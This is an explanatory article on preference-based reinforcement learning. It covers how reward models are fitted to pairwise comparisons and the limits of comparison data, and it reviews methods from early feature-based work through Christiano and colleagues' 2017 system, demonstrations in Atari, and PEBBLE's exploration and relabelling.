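# Preference-based reinforcement learning: the limitations of earlier methods and the remedies proposed

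## How an agent learns a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a real one. At each step it observes the state of the environment, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that rates what it has just done. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode (one run from start to finish), usually with later rewards counting for a little less.

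A designer has to write the reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward for a standard simulated walking task, which adds a term for survival to a term for forward movement and subtracts a penalty for control effort. This works because the simulator reports exact positions and speeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings. A rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. However, a person who watches two attempts at scrambling an egg can often tell which went better.

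Preference-based reinforcement learning relies on that ability. A teacher compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, a second neural network (the reward model) learns from these comparisons to assign a reward to every step, and the agent trains on this learned reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. Many authors use the later name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" interchangeably with "preference-based reinforcement learning", but the later name increasingly covers other kinds of feedback, such as corrections and numerical ratings.

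A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. A Q-function gives the expected return if the agent first takes a given action in that state and then follows the policy. These functions let an algorithm judge an action by its long-run consequences as well as its immediate reward. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), train only on fresh experience from the current policy. Off-policy algorithms, such as SAC (soft actor-critic), also reuse older experience stored in a replay buffer. On-policy training is usually more stable, but off-policy training learns more from each step. The choice matters more than usual in preference-based learning, because the rewards attached to stored experience go out of date whenever the reward model changes.

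### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system set the pattern by running three processes side by side, so the agent never has to wait for a person to answer. In the first, the agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. The second cuts pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and shows them to the teacher. The third refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far and passes the new version to the agent.

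The clips in those experiments lasted one or two seconds. The teacher could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the program discarded the comparison. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. They trained a reward model, instead of having people judge everything, because deep reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience. The teachers saw less than 1% of that experience, and the reward model supplied the rewards for the rest.

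Many later systems instead alternate between collecting comparisons and training. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trains a simulated robot arm with a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together) as the teacher. In each round, the teacher makes a fixed number of comparisons, and the system refits the reward model and then updates a SAC policy. Some limit on comparisons is unavoidable, because a store of 1,000 clips contains 499,500 possible pairs, too many to label.

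New comparisons are needed as the agent improves. A reward model fitted only to the agent's early, unskilled behavior has no data on what a competent agent does, so its predictions about that behavior are unreliable. But refitting the model changes the agent's objective during training, since the same action can earn a different reward after each refit.

### From answers to numbers

Comparisons are not rewards, so the method needs an assumption that connects them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(A) for the summed reward of clip A, meaning the total of the reward model's outputs over the steps in the clip. The predicted chance that the teacher prefers A to B is then

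P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))]

Only the difference between the two sums matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training is then an ordinary two-way classification problem. The cross-entropy loss for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the teacher's choice. The program adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the total loss over all stored comparisons.

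Suppose the reward model gives clip A a summed reward of 3 and clip B a summed reward of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the teacher prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the teacher picks A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the teacher picks B. Training widens the gap between the sums in the first case and narrows it in the second, with a strength proportional to the probability the model had given to the other answer (0.27 and 0.73, respectively). A tie is usually labelled as half a preference for each clip, which gives a loss of about 0.81 here. That loss would be lowest if the two sums were equal.

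A comparison doesn't show which step of a clip made the difference. The reward model has to learn this from comparisons in which similar steps appear in otherwise different clips, which is one reason it needs so many comparisons.

*PrefMoE* (2026), a method for coping with unreliable labels, still trains with the Bradley–Terry equation and the same loss. Bradley–Terry scores each clip alone and combines the scores only in the loss, whereas *Robometer* (2026), a general-purpose reward model for robots, takes in both videos at once and predicts which is preferred. In the paper's own tests on unfamiliar data, this change raised a measure of how well the model ranks attempts from 0.325 to 0.655. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) raises a more basic objection. The formula assumes that people judge clips by summed reward, but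 the paper argues that they respond more to regret, or how far a clip falls short of the best available behaviour.

### What comparisons leave open

If a second reward model gives every step one point more than the first, the sums in the example go from 3 and 2 to 23 and 22 over clips of 20 steps. The difference is still 1, so the prediction is still 73%. In general, adding a constant c to every step's reward adds c × k to the sum of a clip with k steps, and this cancels between clips of equal length. No number of such comparisons can distinguish the two reward models, so the data do not fix the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues set one for convenience by shifting and rescaling the reward model's outputs to have a mean of zero and a constant spread.

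Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes are equally long, because it raises every policy's return by the same amount. If the agent's behaviour determines when the episode ends, the constant can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A direct route of 10 steps has a return of −10, and wandering for 100 steps has a return of −100. If two points are added to every step, the returns become 10 and 100, and the best policy is never to reach the goal. Both versions of the reward fit the teacher's answers equally well. In Knox and colleagues' experiments in similar grid worlds, the standard method failed catastrophically with both human and synthetic preferences unless they corrected for this problem.

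The common remedy is to make all episodes the same length. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, falling over no longer ended the episode but brought a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons. They also made this change because the way an episode ends can reveal information about the task. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning code, illustrates this problem with two classic exercises. In CartPole, the episode ends when a pole falls, and in MountainCar, it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. An algorithm can solve either one by learning only the sign of the reward. If its rewards happen to have the right sign, it will perform well despite having learned almost nothing from its teacher. The library blocks preference learning on such tasks by default.

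A time limit does not cause the same problem. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for these environments, distinguishes termination, where something in the state ends the episode, from truncation, where a time limit ends it. After a truncation, the learning algorithm can estimate the value of the final state as though the agent had continued.

Episodes can also keep their natural endings. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the agent receives only zero reward after an episode ends. If clips can extend past that point, two clips of the same nominal length can contain different numbers of steps from the episode itself. A constant added to the reward at each of those steps then no longer cancels when the clips are compared, so the comparisons carry information about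 the reward's zero point.

Comparisons may not show an agent the relative sizes of rewards. In another example from Knox and colleagues' 2022 work, one action always scores 0, while another has even odds of losing 10 points or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. A teacher who always picks the higher-scoring of two one-step clips will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so the agent can't learn from the answers which action is best. It can learn this from a teacher who sometimes picks the lower-scoring clip, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, because how often that happens depends on the size of the difference in reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out in general which reward functions each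 kind of data leaves indistinguishable. Its analysis supports the finding that noisy comparisons can carry information about the sizes of rewards where noiseless ones carry only their order. Longer clips should narrow this gap in practice, because they add up rewards in many different mixtures.

### How researchers score a method

Most experiments use no people at all. The researcher takes a task that already has a reward, hides that reward from the agent, and has a program answer the comparisons from it. This is the synthetic teacher. In its perfect form it always picks the clip with the higher true summed reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, give two reasons for working this way: answers from people are too slow for testing many algorithms, and nobody can look up a person's true reward function to check the result. (They also simulate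 teachers who make mistakes, since a perfect one flatters the algorithms.)

When the true reward is known, *B-Pref* scores a preference-trained agent by dividing its true return by that of an agent trained on the true reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. A score of 1 means that the two agents did equally well. If the ordinary agent reaches 900 and the preference-trained one 720, the score is 0.8. For manipulation tasks such as closing a drawer, which the robot either completes or doesn't, the measure is the success rate. Either figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many comparisons the agent learned from, so researchers allow each method the same maximum number.

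The hidden reward can itself be poor, which makes the score unreliable. In *PEBBLE*, which introduced an algorithm that many later papers build on, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated walker on its benchmark's own reward. The agent achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 comparisons from a human teacher, it walked on both legs. A synthetic teacher that used the benchmark's reward would not have penalized the one-legged gait.

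Four names recur among the test beds.

- Atari means the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of dozens of Atari 2600 games.
- MuJoCo is strictly a physics engine, but "MuJoCo tasks" usually refers to a set of simulated robots, such as a hopper and a half-cheetah, from the software library OpenAI Gym.
- The DeepMind Control Suite also runs on MuJoCo. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, gave almost all its tasks a reward between 0 and 1 per step and no terminal states, and they evaluate over 1,000 steps, so returns run from 0 to 1,000 and the zero-point problem does not arise.
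- Meta-World, which *Meta-World* (2019) introduced, has 50 manipulation tasks, all for one simulated robot arm.

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that Meta-World's maintainers had replaced the benchmark's reward functions without documenting the change. For picking up and placing an object, the old reward peaked at around 1,200 per step and the new one peaks at 10. When they reran one multi-task algorithm on a set of ten tasks, its success rate was 26% with the old rewards and 74% with the new. They did not test preference-based methods, but a synthetic teacher bases its answers on the same reward functions, so two papers that report the same task and budget may have used different teachers.

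### Two kinds of efficiency

Feedback efficiency is how well an agent performs for a given number of comparisons. Sample efficiency is how well it performs for a given amount of interaction with its environment. Better feedback efficiency saves the teacher's time, while better sample efficiency saves computing time or, with a physical robot, wear and tear. The two costs were similar in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of Atari training cost about $25 in computing and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

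A standard learning curve plots performance against environment steps for a fixed number of comparisons. How early the curve rises reflects sample efficiency, and how high it ends up relative to other methods given the same number of comparisons reflects feedback efficiency.

Lee and colleagues argue in *PEBBLE* that poor sample efficiency leads to poor feedback efficiency, because an agent that learns slowly from its experience needs more supervision along the way. It is also possible to sacrifice some of one to improve the other. *PEBBLE* has its agent explore for 10,000 steps before the teacher answers anything, in the hope that this extra interaction will make the first comparisons more informative. *SENIOR* (2025), which proposes new ways of choosing clips and of exploring, still names poor sample efficiency and poor feedback efficiency as obstacles to using preference-based reinforcement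 learning.

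## Scaling from hand-coded features to deep networks

The preference-based methods of 2011 to 2016 needed very few preference judgments, in some cases about 15, while the deep systems that followed need hundreds or thousands. But the earlier methods were tested on very small tasks and depended on that small scale in ways that ruled out Atari games and robots with dozens of moving parts. Christiano and colleagues removed most of those dependencies at once in 2017, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

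### The early methods

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to program swarms of small robots but had neither a reliable simulator nor a reward function. Their robot ran a policy for a fixed time, and an expert ranked the run against earlier ones. A learning algorithm used the rankings to estimate the return, the robot searched for a policy that scored well on that estimate, and the cycle repeated.

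The estimate needed a description of each run. At every step the robot recorded eight infrared readings and two motor commands. A clustering program grouped similar records into states and calculated μ, the fraction of the run that the robot spent in each state. The estimated return was a weighted sum,

J = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₙμₙ

and the algorithm chose weights that gave higher-ranked runs higher sums. In a simulated maze, with a program playing the expert, the robot reached the target after 39 demonstrations on average. A search that consulted the expert about every candidate policy needed 140.

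Christiano and colleagues later described this line of work as assuming a reward that is linear in hand-coded features. In the 2011 work, however, a program built the features, and with one weight per cluster the sum can represent any reward that depends only on the cluster. But the number of clusters grows quickly as they get narrower. Halving their width multiplies the number by about 4 if the sensor data vary in two independent ways, and by about a million if they vary in twenty. Akrour and colleagues named this exponential growth as the main limitation of their method. With separate weights, the algorithm also learns nothing about similar states from an answer about one state. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) attributed slow progress in a grid world to the way they described the runs. A simulated user had to answer about 30 questions for a grid of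 only 25 squares.

Hand-designed features avoid the growth, but the designer has to know what matters. For balancing a pole on a cart, the 2014 paper used nine features, each measuring how much of the run the pole spent near one combination of angle and angular velocity. Two answers were enough for the algorithm, which gave the highest weight to the feature nearest the balanced position, so the list of features already contained most of the solution. It is hard to imagine anyone writing such a list for the pixels of a video game. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) names eight papers from 2010 to 2016 whose algorithms need a feature-based description of each run.

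The expert also had to judge whole runs, which lasted 2,000 steps in the maze, 3,000 with the pole and up to 30,000 in a bicycle-balancing task. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of runs by choosing each new demonstration for its expected usefulness. About 15 rankings then produced competent policies for two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting doses in a simulated cancer treatment. But each ranking still gave one bit of information about a long stretch of behaviour. In 2014 the same group criticised its earlier method, arguing that long demonstrations make ranking mistakes more likely. They had suspected since 2011 that experts often judge a run by a fragment of it.

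*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used short clips, 10 or 20 steps long in most tasks. It modelled a target policy that the expert has in mind, rather than a reward. In this model, the expert prefers whichever clip is closer to what the target policy would have done from the same starting state, measured by summing the distances between states and actions at each step. The algorithm starts with a probability distribution over policies and updates it after each of the expert's answers.

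The method requires a simulator that can start both clips from the same state, and someone has to supply a distribution of sensible starting states. Most positions of the simulated bicycle lead to a fall whatever the rider does, so comparisons from them are nearly useless, and the clips were started close to balance instead. The policies had between 12 and 100 parameters, all of them feature weights. The questions were answered by a program with access to a good policy, not by people, and it used the same distance rule that the learner assumed. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can recover a policy when its model of the expert is exactly right, but they don't test how well it would work with a person.

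In another tradition, the trainer scored behaviour as it happened. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches the agent and sends positive or negative signals, for instance by pressing buttons. A linear model learns to predict the signal from features of the state and action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent doesn't plan ahead, because the trainer is supposed to have already considered the long-run effects. Knox and Stone's instructions allowed Tetris trainers about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real session.

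TAMER trainers could eventually leave, since the agent can go on using the learned model without them. Some related methods, such as COACH, demand more of the trainer. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) describe COACH in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. Its trainer rates an action relative to the agent's current policy. Christiano and colleagues object that COACH agents learn only in episodes where the trainer gives feedback. One of their own Atari runs lasted 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 steps per second, so under COACH somebody would have to watch for 23 working weeks.

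A deep network alone would not have solved this. Zhang and colleagues report that a later, deep version of TAMER outperformed its human trainers at its task. But those trainers still judged actions in real time, and it is hard to tell whether a particular action by a robot with many joints was good.

### The 2017 design

Christiano and colleagues kept the Akrour group's basic cycle and a way of asking questions similar to Wilson's, but changed most of the rest.

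People compared clips of one to two seconds instead of whole runs. In the robot tasks a clip lasted 1.5 seconds, which was 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and in Atari it lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. A short clip takes less time to judge and gives the reward model fewer steps among which to divide credit for the preference. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. The team estimated that it collected about 100 times as many comparisons as the Akrour group had, for less than 10 times the human effort.

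The team chose the clip length by timing raters. With very short clips, raters needed a while to work out what was happening. With longer clips, rating time grew roughly in proportion to length, so the team used the shortest clips in that range. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) also supports a middle length, for reasons other than rating time. It found in theory and in a small experiment that clips can be too short as well as too long, though its method trains policies without a reward model.

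Unlike Wilson's group, Christiano and colleagues did not assume they could reset the environment to any state, so the two clips usually began from different situations. This makes the answers harder to interpret, because one agent may simply have started in a better position. The instructions for the Atari games told contractors to ignore how the agent had reached its starting position and judge only what happened in the clip.

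Christiano and colleagues used a deep network as the reward model, which removed the need for hand-coded features. For Atari, the network took in four consecutive screen images of 84 by 84 pixels and passed them through four convolutional layers (layers that look for local patterns in an image) and one ordinary layer to produce a single number. The researchers blacked out the score because the network could otherwise have read the reward off the screen. For the robot tasks, two layers of 64 units were enough. The true rewards in these tasks were simple quadratic functions of the observations, and the researchers concede that a simpler model would have worked. The evidence that deep reward models are needed therefore comes from Atari and from the new behaviours the researchers taught.

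Flexible networks create a new problem because they can fit a few hundred answers in many different ways. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" therefore uses an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averages their outputs after putting them on a common scale. It also holds back part of the data from each model to check for overfitting, and adjusts the penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-back data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The ensemble is also used to choose which pairs to show people, namely those on which the models disagree most.

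Training became asynchronous. In the earlier methods, the robot and the expert took turns, which is tolerable for 15 rankings but would be wasteful over a day of training with contractors who come and go.

People also kept comparing clips throughout training. The first comparisons, 500 in Atari and a quarter of the total in the robot tasks, used clips from an untrained policy, because the agent needs some reward to begin with. The number of comparisons per training step then fell, roughly halving as training time doubled. This schedule was a compromise between having a decent reward model early and keeping it current. In Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old clips of bad play did not crowd out the new ones.

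The last change concerns mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of an error shrinks towards zero as the gap between two clips grows. The noise model in the 2014 paper went further and ruled out errors altogether above a certain gap. People aren't like that, since they sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. If P is the Bradley–Terry probability that the teacher prefers clip A, the adjusted prediction is

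P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.1 × ½ = 0.05 + 0.9P

P′ lies between 5% and 95% however far apart the summed rewards are. Suppose clip A's summed reward is 10 higher than clip B's and the contractor picks B by accident. The plain model's loss is about 10 and grows with the gap. The adjusted loss cannot exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.

The adjustment affects training more than the cap suggests. In the plain model, the mistaken answer pushes the two sums together with a strength of almost 1, the maximum. In the adjusted model, the strength is only about 0.0008, which makes the mistake practically harmless, because a small change in the sums hardly alters a prediction that is already near its floor. When A is ahead by only 1 point, an answer of B still has a strength of 0.61, compared with 0.73 in the plain model, so the reward model keeps learning from close comparisons. The drawback is that a correct answer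 also has almost no effect when the reward model is confidently wrong. The paper does not test what the adjustment contributes, and the 10% is an assumption, not a measured error rate.

### Results on robots and games

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged robot walk. With 700 comparisons, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers guess that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

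Feedback from people ranged from half as efficient as the synthetic teacher's to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on the four-legged robot, where it was clearly better. The instructions for that task asked people to put standing upright first, which guided the agent better than the programmed reward's bonus for staying upright.

These human results are weaker evidence than the synthetic ones. Each human curve shows a single run, while each synthetic curve averages five, and one of the paper's authors gave the feedback on two of the eight tasks. The contractors also followed instructions rather than their own tastes. For the hopping robot, for example, they were told to prefer whichever one moved further right and to break ties by height. The experiment therefore tests whether people can communicate a known goal through comparisons, which is easier than finding out what they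 want.

Results on the seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. Agents trained on synthetic comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong with only 3,300 comparisons, and did so more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. On Space Invaders and Breakout they never matched it, though they improved a lot. Training on human comparisons usually worked about as well as training on the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic ones. The paper suggests several causes for the shortfall, including mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and bursts of labelling that covered only a narrow part of the game.

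On Qbert, agents trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, agents trained on human feedback did better than those trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from long before it scored.

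The researchers then taught behaviours for which no reward function existed, answering the comparisons themselves. The hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The half-cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300, although changes in the background confused it. These results have no scores, only videos, but they are still the best argument for the method because people would need it for tasks without a reward function.

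### What happened when they removed each part

To find out which parts of their method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained with synthetic answers. They did not test asynchronous training or the assumption about random answers this way. Removing that assumption would have shown little, because the synthetic teacher made no mistakes.

The robot tasks would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results with single frames instead of clips. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, so they are worth using when the teacher spends most of the time getting oriented rather than watching.

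In another test, the synthetic teacher gave the true total reward of each clip instead of comparing two clips, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Although an exact score contains more information than a comparison, this worked much worse in the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied greatly in size. That variation makes exact scores hard to fit, whereas predicting a comparison requires only the right order. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better. Comparisons therefore had an advantage in the robot tasks besides being easier for people to give.

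Choosing clips by ensemble disagreement had a less certain benefit, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

The most striking failure came from collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained agent concedes constantly and hardly ever scores, so the reward model presumably learned much from the early clips about losing points but little about winning them. It therefore gave high reward to an agent that never conceded, and there were no new comparisons to correct it.

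### Whether labels were already cheap enough

Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost $25 in computing and $36 for 5,000 human comparisons, or roughly five hours of minimum-wage work. Because computing now cost about as much as labour, they concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further was already yielding diminishing returns.

Those figures partly support the argument. At the same wage, paying someone to watch all 930 hours of play would cost about $6,700. Reducing that to $36 saved far more than any later method could, since even free labels would lower the total only from $61 to $25. But labour was still the larger share of the total, so halving the number of comparisons would have cut the bill by 30%.

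The sum is also sensitive to the wage and the time per answer. Minimum-wage contractors can tell whether a robot is moving to the right, but if the task needed a surgeon or an engineer at, say, $100 an hour, the same five hours would cost $500, or 20 times the cost of the computing. Harder judgements also take longer. At 30 seconds per answer instead of under four, the labour would cost about $300 even at minimum wage.

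The $36 also covers only the work of answering. Contractors had to read instructions, play each game for five minutes and be available at the right times. When one of them strayed from the usual schedule, the hopping robot's learning curve became irregular. People were sometimes only half as efficient as the synthetic teacher, so a budget based on synthetic experiments could be too low by a factor of two.

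For physical robots, however, saving interaction would matter much more than saving labels. Collecting 930 hours of experience would take more than five weeks of continuous operation, with repairs and supervision, and the comparisons would be a minor expense.

In simulation, the computing cost depends on the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms because they wanted methods that cope well with a changing reward. If an off-policy algorithm could learn as much from a tenth of the steps at the same cost per step, the computing cost would fall to $2.50 and labour would make up more than 90% of the total. Reducing the number of comparisons would then again save a large share of the total cost.

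## Poor exploration and wasted experience

Two parts of the 2017 design made training less efficient. The first clips came from an untrained policy, which acts more or less at random, so many of them did not differ in any way that mattered. The on-policy algorithms also discarded experience soon after collecting it.

Suppose an untrained agent scores in 1% of its clips in a game that rarely gives points. Only about 2% of random pairs then include a clip with points, so roughly 10 of the first 500 comparisons separate good play from bad. A perfect synthetic teacher labels the other 490 as ties, and a reward model that gives every screen the same reward fits all of them perfectly. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found a high proportion of such ties in two games of this kind, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. A person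 might notice signs of promise that a synthetic teacher ignores, but people also find random play hard to judge.

An on-policy agent learns only from its latest experience and discards the rest. This is wasteful because a reward model trained on the teacher's comparisons can score any step, old or new, without further queries to the teacher. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) rejects PPO as too sample-inefficient for physical robots and uses off-policy algorithms instead.

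The two problems are connected because an on-policy agent that explored widely at the start would give the teacher better clips but couldn't reuse that experience later to learn the task.

### Starting from demonstrations

One way to get useful clips early is to have a person do the task first. Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons on nine Atari games. A professional game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each game, which at 15 steps per second is between 12 minutes (Breakout) and 84 minutes (Qbert) of play.

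1. The agent pre-trains on the demonstrations. Its Q-function learns to value the tester's action in each recorded state above every other action by a fixed margin.
2. The resulting policy plays the game, and the teacher compares 500 pairs of clips from its play.
3. In some experiments, a program adds 1,000 automatic labels. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips from step 2 with a random clip from the demonstrations and marks the demonstration as better.
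4. The reward model trains on all these comparisons. The agent then pre-trains on the demonstrations again, this time with learned rewards.
5. For 500 rounds, the agent plays 100,000 steps, the teacher compares some of the new clips, and the reward model trains further. The number of new comparisons per round falls over time.

The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, and shorter ones used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. A synthetic teacher answered in most of the experiments.

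Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons they had. Extra comparisons didn't help on Hero either, another game that is hard to explore. Agents with demonstrations improved on all three games. On Qbert, agents with demonstrations did better after about 1,100 comparisons than agents without them did after 6,800. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

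Demonstrations got the agents started but didn't bring them up to the tester's level. With automatic labels and the full schedule, they scored about 3,000 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the tester averaged 33,220, and 35,000 on Hero, where the tester averaged 71,023. Learning from comparisons explains little of the gap on Montezuma's Revenge, because the same algorithm reached only 4,640 with the game's real score as its reward. On Hero it reached 106,000 with the real score, so the learned reward greatly reduced performance in that game.

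Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They assumed 750 comparisons an hour, so the full schedule of comparisons takes about nine hours, while recording the demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge took 20 minutes. They did not count the time the tester spent learning to play the games well.

The method also depends on how well the demonstrator plays. On Enduro, a driving game, the tester averaged 641 points. Agents with no demonstrations reached about 1,600, and agents with demonstrations and automatic labels reached about 1,200. Step 1 is the likely reason, because the agent had to keep valuing the tester's actions above the alternatives throughout training. When the researchers phased out this requirement, Enduro scores rose but scores on Montezuma's Revenge fell. Automatic labels have a similar weakness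 because they assume that anything the tester did was better than anything the agent did early on. They lowered scores on Breakout, where the tester never used the trick of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks.

The human teachers in these experiments seem to have tried to guide exploration through comparisons alone, by preferring clips in which the agent appeared to explore in particular directions, but the resulting rewards trapped it in repetitive behaviour.

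### PEBBLE

Many tasks, probably including a backflip on a one-legged robot, have no expert who can demonstrate them. PEBBLE gets its first clips from the agent's own exploration rather than from demonstrations. It also replaces the on-policy algorithm with an off-policy one so that the agent can reuse past experience.

**Exploration before any comparisons.** For its first 10,000 steps, the agent has no task. Its reward is for visiting states unlike those it has already visited, and the formula for this reward comes from state entropy,

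H = −E[log p(s)]

where p(s) is the density of the agent's visits around state s, and E is the average over visited states. Entropy is high when the visits are spread out and low when they are bunched together. The difficulty is that nobody knows p(s) for a robot whose state is a long list of joint angles and speeds.

Distances between states provide an estimate. Take N stored states, pick one, and let d be the distance from it to its k-th nearest neighbour. About k of the N states then lie inside a ball of radius d, so the density there is roughly k divided by N times the ball's volume. In q dimensions the volume is proportional to d to the power q, which gives

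−log p(s) ≈ q × log d + log(N/k) + constant

Only d varies from one state to another, so Lee and colleagues drop the rest and use log d as the reward. A state whose k-th neighbour is 0.1 away earns −2.3, and one whose k-th neighbour is 1 away earns 0. As the agent fills in a region, the neighbours there get closer and the reward falls, which pushes the agent elsewhere. (The program also divides the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep its scale steady.)

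By the end of this phase, the agent has stored varied experience and has a policy that produces somewhat coherent movement, and the teacher's first comparisons draw on both.

**Learning from old experience.** PEBBLE then alternates between sessions of comparisons and training with SAC. SAC stores each step as a state, an action, a reward r and the next state s′. It trains the Q-function towards a target,

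target = r + γ × V(s′)

where γ is the discount on later rewards (0.99 here) and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, including a small bonus for keeping the choice of action varied. The policy then shifts towards actions with high Q-values.

The state, action and next state stored in the replay buffer remain correct, but the stored reward is only what the reward model predicted at the time. Suppose the first reward model gave a step 0.6, and the new model, trained after the teacher answered more comparisons, gives it −0.2. If the next state is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.99, the target should now be −0.2 + 9.9 = 9.7, but the stored reward still gives 0.6 + 9.9 = 10.5. A similar step taken now enters the buffer with the new reward. SAC would train on both, so the Q-function would fit a mix of the current reward model and several outdated ones.

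To address this, PEBBLE relabels the entire buffer after every update of the reward model, replacing all the stored rewards with the new model's predictions. This takes computing time but requires no new interaction or comparisons. It also turns the 10,000 steps from the exploration phase into ordinary training data by replacing their novelty rewards with task rewards. However, the Q-function still needs further training to reflect the new rewards. If the new reward model is wrong about old states, relabelling also spreads its errors through the whole buffer.

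Ibarz and colleagues had done something similar in 2018 with an off-policy algorithm. Their program stored no rewards and instead computed them from the current reward model whenever it drew a batch. Their scores suggest that reusing experience isn't enough by itself. Without demonstrations, their agents scored about 3,000 on BeamRider and 5,800 on Qbert, where Christiano and colleagues' on-policy agents had scored 10,000 and 13,000 with fewer comparisons. On Breakout, Ibarz and colleagues' agents did better, scoring 100 against 20.

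Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with a synthetic teacher and ten runs per setting. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on all three tasks. Their on-policy baseline, a version of the 2017 method rebuilt around PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100 comparisons. This is a fair way to compare the methods because it measures each against its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward.

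To separate the effects of relabelling and exploration, the researchers added them in turn on one task, a four-legged robot learning to walk, with 1,400 comparisons. Relabelling improved performance significantly. Adding the exploration phase made learning faster and raised final performance further. Exploration also helped the PPO baseline on two of the three tasks, so its benefit doesn't depend on off-policy learning, although PPO could not reuse the exploratory steps afterwards.

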